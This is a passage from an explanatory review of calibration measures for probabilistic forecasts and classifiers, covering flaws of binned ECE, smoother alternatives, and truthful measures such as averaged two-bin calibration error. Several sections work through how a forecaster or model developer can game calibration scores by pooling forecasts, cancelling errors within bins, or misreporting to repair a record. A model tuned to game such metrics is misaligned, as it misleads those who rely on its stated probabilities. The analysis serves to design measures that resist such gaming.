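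Some comparisons depend less on the bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared calibration methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, and their ranking stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. Each image supplies many forecasts, which probably keeps the noise low. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on pretrained image classifiers, so the worst theoretical cases may be uncommon. Minderer and colleagues found that the list of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE rarely changed with the bins.

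Language models pose a different problem because they tend to state the same few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence, from 0 to 100, in its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the stated values were near the top, such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by about 13% of its value, because moving a boundary slightly shifts a large block of answers into another bin. When a model uses so few values, an analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the gap at each value separately.

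### Nudging identical forecasts apart

Even without bins or noise, ECE can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases. The event never happens in the first case and always happens in the second. A forecaster who says 50% in both cases has an ECE of zero, but one who says 49% in the first and 51% in the second has an ECE of 0.49.

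The nudge makes the forecasts more useful because they now separate the two cases perfectly. The Brier score improves only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2401, because the change is small. Builders who treat the forecasts as true probabilities do at least as well as they would with a forecast of 50% every day, and those whose cost is between 0.49 and 0.51 do better.

Binning doesn't reliably remove the jump. With an odd number of equal-width bins, such as 5, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero. With an even number, such as 10, a bin boundary falls at 50% and the binned ECE is 0.49. Similarly, Błasiok and colleagues expect ECE to exaggerate the miscalibration of many neural networks, because a network may give a slightly different forecast for each case.

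No formula can estimate ECE reliably from data alone. Suppose all the forecasts are close to 50% and none of them ever repeats. In the first case, each outcome is a fresh coin toss, so the forecaster is calibrated. In the second, a coin toss has fixed the outcome in advance for each possible forecast value, so it might always rain after a forecast of 50.01% and never after 50.02%. The average squared gap is zero in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Because no forecast repeats, data from the two cases look exactly alike, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them, however large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result. Fixing the problem therefore requires either an assumption about how the gaps vary or a measure other than ECE.

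### Exploiting the bins

Someone who trains or adjusts a model to lower its binned ECE can do so by making errors cancel within a bin. Suppose the forecaster who said 62% and 68% had originally said 61% and 67%. The binned ECE would have been 0.01. Adding one percentage point to both forecasts lowers it to zero, but the ECE without bins stays at 0.23. Correcting the order of the forecasts, by saying 68% on the wetter days and 62% on the drier ones, would improve the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.216. The binned ECE would stay at zero, so someone trying only to lower it would have no reason to make that correction.

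Nixon and colleagues saw a milder effect on ImageNet. They used temperature scaling to minimize different calibration measures, then scored the results by ECE, which has evenly spaced bins. The average ECE was 0.032 when the minimized measure also had evenly spaced bins and 0.048 when its bins held equal numbers of forecasts. Some of the difference arises because the measures with evenly spaced bins were more similar to ECE.

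Concentrating forecasts in fewer bins reduces the noise in binned ECE. Lu and colleagues describe questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 questions and ten bins, a forecaster who states the true probabilities can expect a binned ECE of about 0.03. One who always says 50% can expect about 0.01, because all the forecasts share one bin and the noise averages out. With 100 bins, the truthful forecaster's expected score rises to about 0.1, while the constant forecaster's stays at about 0.01.

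An evaluator can change the score without changing the forecasts by choosing the bins after seeing the results. The developer of Model Y would prefer to report the score with 20 bins, and the developer of Model X would prefer 2,000. Fixing the bins in advance prevents this choice, but doesn't prevent cancellation or remove the noise.

### Better estimates of ECE

The simplest fix is to put the same number of forecasts in every bin. An accurate image classifier is usually very confident, so with equal-width bins, most of its forecasts fall into the top bin and the others are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had less bias for every binned measure they tested. But errors within an equal-count bin can still cancel out and go undetected, and each bin still has some noise.

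Bias correction reduces the noise by estimating it and subtracting it. Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker, and separately Jochen Bröcker, proposed corrections of this kind for the Brier score's terms in 2012. When all $n_k$ forecasts in a bin are the same, the corrected squared gap is

$$(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)^2-\frac{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}{n_k-1}.$$

For example, if 55 of 100 events with a 50% forecast happen, the squared gap is 0.0025. The correction is 0.55 × 0.45/99, which is also 0.0025, so subtracting it leaves zero. If only 52 happen, the result is slightly negative. Allowing negative results keeps the average right over many samples. The correction can't detect errors that cancel within a bin. The same noise inflates estimates of resolution, which need their own correction.

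Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-sized bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. This assumes that events become more common as the forecast rises. On simulated data resembling real classifiers, ECE-sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the bias-corrected estimate, but the latter did better when the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models because ordinary ECE is sensitive to the bins.

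The calibration estimate a developer uses can affect which correction they choose. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers, choosing between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression for each. Choosing by ordinary binned ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by ECE-sweep gave it for seven. But they judged which method was best using fitted curves that never fall, so the comparison shares ECE-sweep's main assumption, that outcomes don't become less common as forecasts rise. That assumption fails in the 62%-or-68% example, where rain is less common after the higher forecast. ECE-sweep would put all those forecasts in one bin and give an error of zero.

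In 2021, Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed using isotonic regression to choose the bins. The method starts with each distinct forecast in its own group and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. It then measures miscalibration by how much the Brier score improves when each group's observed frequency replaces the original forecasts. In the same example, it would merge the two forecasts and replace both with 65%, which improves the score by 0.0129. This is less than the true reliability term of 0.0529 because the method can't fit frequencies that fall as forecasts rise, but it still detects some miscalibration.

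*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with any method that can learn a correction from data. To estimate ECE, the analyst then only needs to know whether each forecast is too high or too low, not by how much. The analyst adds up y − p for the forecasts the correction would raise, subtracts it for those it would lower, and divides by the number of forecasts. Getting the direction wrong changes the estimate little when the forecast is close to the true probability.

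Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, avoids both bins and a fitted correction. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and multiplies each one's error by the error of its neighbour:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1}).$$

When forecasts are calibrated, the errors of neighbouring forecasts are unrelated, so their products average zero. If neighbouring forecasts share a gap of 0.23, the products average 0.23². On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is only slightly lower unless the gaps change direction very often. For the pattern that repeats 25 times, the true squared error is 0.04. With 1,000 forecasts, rankECE is guaranteed to average at least 0.019, whereas five bins would show no error even with unlimited data.

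Chatterjee and Barber also tested the method on four models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Nobody knows the true value for real models, so they used a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. For all four models, the method came closer to this reference than binned estimates did.

### Distance to calibration and smooth calibration error

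Błasiok and colleagues instead measure the distance to calibration, the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(p)=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|p-g|.$$

The distance is 0.01 for the forecaster who says 49% and 51%, because moving both forecasts to 50% would make them calibrated. A small change in the forecasts changes the distance only slightly.

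The distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster is hard to calculate because that forecaster might give different forecasts for two cases that originally had the same one. Finding it can therefore require information about the cases themselves. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that exact calculation is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. The number of samples needed to estimate the distance also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

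Smooth calibration error is a practical substitute that uses only forecasts and outcomes. It is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p)=\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(p)\,(y-p)\,],$$

where the weight w(p) must stay between −1 and 1 and can't change by more than p does. Without the limit on how fast w changes, the best choice would be 1 wherever forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, which gives ECE. With the limit, the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02, so the opposite errors almost cancel and the result is about 0.005.

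Błasiok and colleagues proved that smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the smallest distance from perfect calibration consistent with the forecasts and outcomes. The true distance can be much larger, up to roughly the square root of that smallest distance. A measure that uses only the forecasts and outcomes, with no other information about the cases, can narrow this range by at most a constant factor.

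They also suggest that people who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result. With ten bins, a binned ECE of zero would then become 0.1. The total is an upper limit on the distance to calibration, and adding the width removes much of the benefit of choosing wide bins.

SmoothECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran's *Smooth ECE* (2024), replaces the bins with overlapping averages weighted by a bell-shaped curve. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method smooths the errors y − p and sets the width of the curve equal to the resulting SmoothECE, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a width. Another measure described in the review has the same name but smooths the outcomes and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

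### Cumulative plots

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by sorting the forecasts and plotting a running total of the errors:

$$C_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i).$$

A flat line means the forecasts are calibrated. The line rises where forecasts are too low and falls where they are too high, and its slope gives the size of the gap between forecasts and outcomes. Two numbers summarize the plot: its greatest distance from zero, and its range, which is the difference between its highest and lowest points. For 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the expected range from noise alone is at most about 0.025, and this doesn't depend on a bin count because the plot uses no bins.

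In the 62%-or-68% example, the line rises to 0.115 and then falls back to zero, so the plot shows the errors that one bin would hide. But errors that change direction rapidly still cancel. In the pattern that repeats 25 times, the line rises by only 0.004 before it turns, so it would take tens of thousands of forecasts to distinguish the pattern from noise. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say that nobody can fudge these measures because they have no settings, but an evaluator could still decide after seeing the results whether to report them.

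The measures can disagree sharply, even with unlimited data:

| Measure | 62% and 68% forecasts | 49% and 51% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Range of the cumulative plot | 0.115 | 0.245 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The small values for the distance and the smooth calibration error make sense for the 49%-or-51% forecaster, whose nudge harmed nobody, but are less reassuring for the 62%-or-68% forecaster. Moving both forecasts to 65% would make them calibrated, so the distance is only 0.03, but a builder with a cost of 0.65 loses 0.20 a day by trusting the forecasts instead of correcting them. ECE without bins limits such losses, although it is harder to estimate.

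### Constant forecasts under the repaired measures

None of these repairs rewards resolution. Theorists call a calibration measure complete if it approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster as the data grow, and sound if it doesn't approach zero for any miscalibrated forecaster. According to Błasiok and colleagues, binned ECE is complete but not sound, because errors can cancel inside a bin. ECE without bins, smooth calibration error and the cumulative measures are complete and sound. The Brier score is sound but not complete, because even a calibrated forecaster gets a positive score when the outcomes are uncertain.

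Any complete measure must give A and B the same score in the long run, because both are calibrated, even though B forecasts 60% on every question. C has a better Brier score than B but a worse smooth calibration error.

Adding sharpness to the plot can help. Chidambaram and Ge found that SmoothECE diagrams still revealed problems with giving every image the same confidence. But they found it harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression in those diagrams than in their own, because only their own show sharpness.

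## When does a well-informed forecaster gain by misreporting?

A forecaster who knows much more than the base rate can look better calibrated by hiding that knowledge. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld considers a Chicago weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day, which is about how often it rains there. The forecaster would be almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score would worsen from the usual 0.13 to about 0.16, but a judge who looked only at calibration wouldn't notice.

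Seidenfeld also describes a subtler trick. Suppose it has rained on only 47% of the days with a 50% forecast, and the forecaster is certain that it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster can improve the calibration record by saying 50% instead of 100%. If 47 of 100 such days were wet, doing this before six certain wet days brings the total to 53 out of 106, exactly half. But each of the six forecasts has a squared error of 0.25 instead of zero, and anyone who relies on them will be less prepared for rain than they should be.

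A forecaster who says 20% every day can group together days that they know have different chances of rain. A forecaster who is certain of rain can also say 50% to repair their record if, by bad luck, it rained on too few of the earlier days they gave a 50% chance. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, call these strategies "coarse-grained binning" and "cover-up", respectively. The first works even if the forecaster must submit every forecast before seeing any outcome, but the second works only if they see earlier outcomes before making later forecasts.

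In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, a post on his blog Minding Our Way, the AI researcher Nate Soares describes trying to improve his calibration with a phone game that plots it as the player answers questions. When too few of his 80% answers had been right, he was tempted to repair the plot by recording answers he was 90% sure of as 80%. He felt a weaker version of the same temptation with his private record of predictions, which nobody else was scoring.

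Suppose only 10 of a forecaster's 20 predictions at 80% have come true, when 16 should have. Recording a 90% prediction as 80% reduces the shortfall of six by 0.1 on average, so eliminating it takes about 60 such predictions. Recording certainties as 80% takes only 30, because 40 out of 50 predictions will then have come true. An honest forecaster would instead ask whether things that feel 80% likely are really closer to 60%. Soares's game also showed an accuracy score, which this misreporting would lower, but he still found the neat calibration graph hard to resist.

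### Pooling when all forecasts are scored at once

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which pooling has a very large effect. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two questions have the same probability, so an honest forecaster never repeats a forecast. The observed frequency for each forecast is then either 0 or 1, so every gap is at least 1/3. The ECE without bins is therefore also at least 1/3, and it averages about 0.48 however many questions there are.

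A forecaster who says 50% every time has only one gap between forecast and observed frequency, and it comes from chance. With 300 questions, the expected ECE is about 0.023. Even someone who says 55% every time, which is five points too high on average, would get only about 0.05. The honest forecaster has the best Brier score, at 0.241 compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

Binning the forecasts makes the constant forecaster's advantage much smaller. With ten equal-width bins, the honest forecaster's expected ECE on 300 questions falls to about 0.045, still about twice the constant forecaster's. Hartline and colleagues note that smooth calibration error is approximately truthful when all the forecasts are scored together, meaning that an honest forecaster's error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable error.

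Pooling can lower expected ECE even when an honest forecaster would repeat each forecast many times. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain will be 10% on 30 days, 20% on another 30, and so on up to 100%. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the number of wet days at each one will typically differ from the expected number by one or two. The absolute differences add up to about 16 days out of 300, an ECE of 0.055. If the forecaster says 55% every day, the expected difference is only about six days, an ECE of 0.019, because an excess of rain at one probability offsets a shortage at another.

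The advantage of misreporting grows if the honest forecaster draws finer distinctions as the record gets longer. In Qiao and Valiant's version, the number of different probabilities is the cube root of the number of days. A million days therefore gives 100 probabilities, and the expected ECE is about 0.0031 for the honest forecaster and about 0.0003 for the constant forecaster.

### Repairing the record as outcomes arrive

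*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of repair. In weather terms, the days come in blocks of three. The first day of each block has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet. The forecaster knows this pattern and sees each day's weather before making the next forecast.

| | True chance of rain | Honest forecast | Misreport if day 1 was wet | Misreport if day 1 was dry |
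|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Day 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Day 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The misreporting forecaster forecasts 50% on two days in every block, and exactly one of those days is wet. The 0% and 100% forecasts are always right, so the ECE is zero at the end of every block, whatever the weather on the uncertain days.

The honest forecaster's ECE depends on luck. Over 100 blocks, the number of wet days among the 100 days with a 50% forecast differs from 50 by about 4 on average. Dividing that difference by the 300 forecasts gives an expected ECE of about 0.013.

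Misreporting doubles the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167 and harms people who take the forecasts at face value. Suppose covering a building site costs 0.6 and rain on an uncovered site costs 1. A builder who follows the honest forecaster pays an average of 1.10 per block, while one who follows the misreporting forecaster pays 1.30. The second builder pays more because in half the blocks the forecaster knows it will rain on day 3 but says 50%, so the builder leaves the site uncovered.

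Repair can also take far fewer misreports than this. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which all the uncertain days come first, followed by all the dry days and then all the wet ones. The forecaster can honestly say 50% on each of the first 100 days and then count how many were wet. If 54 were, saying 50% on eight of the dry days makes the record 54 out of 108. On average, the forecaster needs only about eight misreports in 300 forecasts. The ECE is again zero, but the Brier score rises only from 0.083 to about 0.090.

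Misreporting can repair a forecaster's calibration record only if the later weather offsets the earlier errors. If too many of the 50% days were wet and only wet days remain, saying 50% again makes the record worse. Qiao and Valiant use this limitation to construct weather sequences that make the record hard to repair. They prove that on these sequences every forecaster, honest or not, has a total calibration error that grows at least as fast as about $T^{0.528}$, where T is the number of days.

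A forecaster who anticipates the problem may still avoid it. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a run of days with a 50% chance of rain followed by an equally long run of certain rain. The forecaster can deliberately forecast too high from the start, at 62.5%. After 100 uncertain days, about 50 will have been wet instead of the 62.5 that the forecasts implied. The forecaster then keeps saying 62.5% for about 33 days of certain rain, until about 83 of 133 days have been wet, and is honest from then on. Forecasting too high at first makes it almost certain that there will be too few wet days, an error that the later rain can correct.

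### Repair without certain outcomes

These examples rely on days when the forecaster is certain of the weather. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, show that repair can work even if every event is an independent toss of a fair coin. They measure the distance from calibration as a total over all $T$ forecasts, not an average. This distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ for an honest forecaster, who says 50% every time, but no faster than $(\log T)^{3/2}$ under a strategy they give.

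Under this strategy, the forecaster says 50% for the first half of the tosses. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and 2,540 of the first 5,000 come up heads, 40 more than expected. The forecaster then raises the forecast slightly, say to 52%. Each toss still has a 50% chance of heads, so on average the forecasts exceed the outcomes by 0.02 per toss. After about 2,000 tosses, they have offset the 40 extra heads. The forecaster then repeats the strategy on the remaining tosses.

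If 1,000 of those 2,000 tosses come up heads, the record after 7,000 tosses is very close to calibrated. It would become calibrated if 80 of the 50% forecasts that were followed by heads, and all of the 52% forecasts, were changed to 51.9%. There would then be 2,460 heads in 4,920 tosses at 50% and 1,080 heads in 2,080 tosses at 51.9%. These changes add up to about 3, while an honest forecaster with the same tosses would need changes adding up to 40.

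The same trick makes the forecaster's ECE worse. ECE scores the 50% and 52% forecasts separately, so the errors of 40 at each add up to 80, compared with 40 for the honest forecaster. Qiao and Valiant describe forecasting 50% every time as the best strategy against fair coins under ECE. The two errors mostly cancel under a measure that blends nearby forecasts.

Haghtalab and colleagues extended the result from fair coins to every sequence of independent events whose probabilities all stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as between 10% and 90%. On any such sequence, the honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, while a forecaster who knows the probabilities in advance can keep it to about $(\log T)^{3/2}$ by misreporting.

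Their method compares the average probability in the first half of the sequence with the average over the whole sequence. If the two are close, the forecaster does roughly what Qiao and Zheng's forecaster does. If they are far apart, the forecaster combines pooling with repair by giving one forecast halfway between the two averages.

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 30% on each of 500 days and 70% on each of the next 500. The average chance is 30% over the first half and 50% overall, so the forecaster picks a number between the two and says 40% every day. After 500 days, it has rained on about 150 days, while the forecasts implied 200. Rain is then more frequent than forecast, which makes up the shortfall in about 167 days. At that point the forecaster stops saying 40%, having seen rain on about 267 of 667 days, or 40%, and starts the method again for the remaining days. The forecaster's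 Brier score over the 667 days is about 0.24, worse than the 0.21 for honest forecasts, which would have separated the drier days from the wetter ones.

The theorem describes how the errors grow, so we can infer little from it about short records. Ignoring constant factors, $\sqrt{T}$ is 32 and $(\log T)^{3/2}$ is 18 for 1,000 forecasts, compared with 1,000 and 51 for a million.

### Which measures reward misreporting

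Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures by looking for sequences on which honest forecasts score badly and misreported ones score well. The table shows the largest gaps they found, with errors summed over T forecasts.

| Measure | Honest forecaster's total error | Misreporting forecaster's total error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | Proportional to T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error, distance to calibration, interval calibration error, Laplace-kernel calibration error | Proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ | 0 |
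| U-calibration error | Proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Brier score and other proper scores | Lowest possible | Never lower than the honest forecaster's |

Interval calibration error groups forecasts into bins and adds a penalty for wide bins. Laplace-kernel calibration error is another way to blend nearby forecasts. The two regret-based measures calculate how much better users could have done. U-calibration error compares the forecasts with the best single forecast for the whole period, while maximum swap regret compares them with the best replacement for each value the forecaster used. Both take the worst case over all proper scores with a limited range.

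The three-day blocks produce every gap in the second row. At the end of each block the misreporting forecaster's record is exactly calibrated, and all four measures give such a record an error of zero, so changing how a measure groups or smooths the forecasts doesn't help. Proper scores avoid this problem because they score each forecast separately, so a misreport today can't make up for bad luck last week. But they are not complete, because uncertain outcomes keep them above zero even when the forecasts are truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues also designed a complete and sound measure that removes most of the incentive to misreport.

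The gap is larger for ECE because the forecaster can combine pooling with repair. Suppose the uncertain day in each block has a slightly different chance of rain, somewhere between 25% and 75%. The honest forecaster never repeats those forecasts, so each one is compared with a single outcome and differs from it by at least 0.25. If the chances are spread evenly over that range, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.15, however many blocks there are. A misreporting forecaster says 50% on all the uncertain days, repairs each block as before and gets an ECE of zero.

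The gap is this large only because the forecasts never repeat. If the honest forecaster rounded to whole percentages, the expected ECE after 10,000 blocks would be about 0.009.

### How large is the incentive?

In some situations, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the forecaster's record grows, while in others it stays large. The table gives the expected ECE, computed without bins, for four of the examples.

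| Example | Honest, 300 forecasts | Honest, 30,000 forecasts | Misreporting, 300 forecasts | Misreporting, 30,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day blocks, uncertain day always 50% | 0.013 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-day blocks, a different chance each time | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten probabilities from 10% to 100%, pooled | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| A different probability for every question, pooled | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |

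In the first and third rows, the honest forecaster's error is only noise, and making 100 times as many forecasts reduces it to a tenth. A gain of 0.013 is small compared with the miscalibration of many real systems. For example, the uncorrected image classifier that Chidambaram and Ge tested had an ECE of 0.094. If a judge only checks whether the ECE is below 0.05, a well-informed forecaster with a long record has little reason to misreport.

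The second and fourth rows are more worrying for machine learning, where forecasts rarely repeat. But with binning, most of this otherwise permanent gap shrinks as more data is collected.

A small gain from misreporting can still decide a contest. Suppose an honest forecaster and a misreporting one face the same 100 three-day blocks, and the lower ECE wins. The honest forecaster can at best tie, and only if exactly 50 of the uncertain days are wet, which has about an 8% chance of happening. With 10,000 blocks, the difference in ECE is ten times smaller, but the honest forecaster is more likely to lose because the chance of a tie falls to 0.8%.

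Judging forecasters partly by the Brier score deters misreporting only if the score has enough weight. In Gokul and colleagues' version of the example, each misreport lowers the total calibration error by 0.5 and raises the total squared error by 0.25. A judge who added the ECE to the Brier score would still reward misreporting. To prevent this, the judge would have to give the Brier score more than twice the weight of the ECE. Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive one by one, every complete and sound calibration measure rewards misreporting in some situation, although the gain can be exponentially small.

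All these strategies also assume a great deal of knowledge, though pooling needs only a good estimate of the average probability, which many forecasters have. Repair needs either events the forecaster is nearly certain about or a long run of events with known probabilities. Weather forecasters and quiz players often have near-certain cases they can use. A model that classifies a fixed set of images in a single batch cannot use repair, as Qiao and Valiant point out, but its developer can still pool.

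Evidence that people misreport in these ways is thin. Soares describes only his own impulses, and he suspects that he missed most of the occasions when he gave in to them. Foster and Hart suggest checking whether forecasters' current errors tend to balance their past ones. If a forecaster is honest and knows the true probabilities, the next day with a 50% forecast has a 50% chance of rain whatever the earlier record. But if the forecaster misreports to repair the record, rain is more likely on that day when too few of the earlier 50% days were rainy. The pattern is obvious in the three-day blocks, because the second 50% day always has the opposite weather from the first. A reliability diagram can't show this, since it leaves out the order of the forecasts.

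## Can a calibration measure be built that does not reward misreporting?

A calibration measure can completely remove the reward for misreporting if the forecaster submits every forecast before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. If the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, no sensible calibration measure can completely remove that reward, though some can make it very small.

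A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It should also be complete, meaning that the error approaches zero for calibrated forecasters as the data grow, and sound, meaning that it does not for miscalibrated ones. It is easy to satisfy any two of these conditions. A measure that is always zero is truthful and complete but not sound, the Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, and smooth calibration error is complete and sound but not truthful.

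Hartline and colleagues explain why it seems impossible for a measure to be complete, sound and truthful at once. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A complete measure must give almost no error to someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, and none to someone who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. A forecaster halfway between them, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, is badly miscalibrated, so a sound measure must assign a large error. Yet a truthful measure's error should fall steadily as forecasts move towards the outcomes, as the Brier score does.

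The conflict disappears when the outcomes are independent. A forecast for a whole sequence gives a probability to every possible sequence. The forecast halfway between "a fair coin toss every day" and "exactly this sequence" gives each of those two a 50% chance. Under that forecast the days are not independent, because a single outcome that differs from the exact sequence would rule that sequence out. Saying 75% and 25% on independent days is a different forecast, so the rule about moving closer does not apply to it.

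### Removing the division by group size

Suppose a forecaster knows that 50 questions each have a 40% chance of a yes and another 50 each have a 60% chance. If the forecaster reports those probabilities, the reliability term has two groups of 50, each with an expected squared gap of 0.24/50 = 0.0048. If the forecaster says 50% every time, there is one group of 100, and its larger size halves the expected squared gap to 0.24/100 = 0.0024.

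Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage by not dividing by group size. Their measure adds up the errors in each group, squares each total, adds the squares and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The expected squared total is 50 × 0.24 = 12 for each of the honest forecaster's two groups and 100 × 0.24 = 24 for the single pooled group. Both forecasters therefore have an expected error of 24/100² = 0.0024.

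This works because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, however we group them. Let $p_i$ be the true probability for question i and $r_i$ the forecaster's report. In a group B, the expected squared total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in B}p_i(1-p_i).$$

Adding up the groups and dividing by T², where T is the number of forecasts, gives

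$$\text{expected error}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_B\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2}_{\text{error against the true probabilities}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{constant}}.$$

The forecaster can't change the constant, and honest reports make the first term zero. The grouping can depend on the forecasts and on random draws but not on the outcomes, so the proof doesn't cover methods like ECE-sweep, which uses the outcomes to choose its bins.

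One measure of this kind needs only small changes to common practice. Sort the forecasts, break ties at random and divide them into m bins of equal size. Since every bin has T/m forecasts, dividing by bin size only multiplies the total by a constant. The average squared gap across the bins,

$$\frac{m}{T^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B_j}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2,$$

is therefore truthful if the analyst fixes m in advance. The usual version, which averages absolute gaps, is not, because absolute errors don't add up the way variances do. Hartline and colleagues suggest using about $T^{1/3}$ bins, which is ten for 1,000 forecasts. The number has to grow with the data, or opposite errors could go on cancelling inside a wide bin.

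### Averaged two-bin calibration error

Their main proposal, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), avoids choosing a number of bins. It splits the forecasts at a boundary q, squares the total error on each side, and averages the result over all values of q from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ATB}=\frac{1}{T^2}\int_0^1\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{r_i<q}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{r_i\ge q}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]dq.$$

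Suppose someone forecasts 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on four questions, and the answers are no, yes, no and yes. The errors $r_i-y_i$ are 0.2, −0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. The totals change only when q passes one of the forecasts, so there are five cases.

| Boundary q | Total error below q | Total error above q | Sum of squares | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
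| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Weighting each sum of squares by its width gives 0.088, and dividing by 4² gives an ATB of 0.0055. If the four forecasts were the true probabilities, the expected ATB would be (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.09)/16 = 0.046, so the errors in this sample happened to cancel unusually well. With two equal-sized bins, the average gaps are −0.15 and 0.25, so the average squared gap is 0.0425, compared with an expected 0.0925.

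Two bins are enough if the boundary between them varies, although a single fixed boundary would let many errors cancel. Smooth calibration error measures how large the sum of the errors can be when they are multiplied by a slowly changing weight. Any such weight is a combination of steps at different boundaries, so if the weighted sum is large, the errors on either side of many of those boundaries must be large too. Hartline and colleagues use this to show that a version of ATB with absolute values is always between two-thirds of the smooth calibration error and six times it. That version isn't truthful, but it is similar enough to ATB that they can use it to prove ATB is complete and sound.

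Like smooth calibration error, ATB changes little when the forecasts change little. The 49%-or-51% forecaster, whose ECE is 0.49, has an ATB of only about 0.0024 with unlimited data. ATB is also quick to compute, because its slowest step is sorting the forecasts.

The guarantee depends on the outcomes being independent. Suppose forecasters must predict whether the Reds will win a match and whether the Blues will, and the Reds have a 90% chance. An honest forecaster says 90% and 10%, and has an expected ATB of 0.036. Someone who says 50% to both always has an ATB of zero, because the two errors cancel whoever wins. Test writers who want truthful answers therefore need to avoid such linked questions.

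### More than two possible answers

Lu and colleagues extended the equal-sized-bin measure to classifiers that choose among many classes. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a photograph of a cat?", calculate the measure for each and average the results. The average remains truthful because reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error for every class, and therefore for the average.

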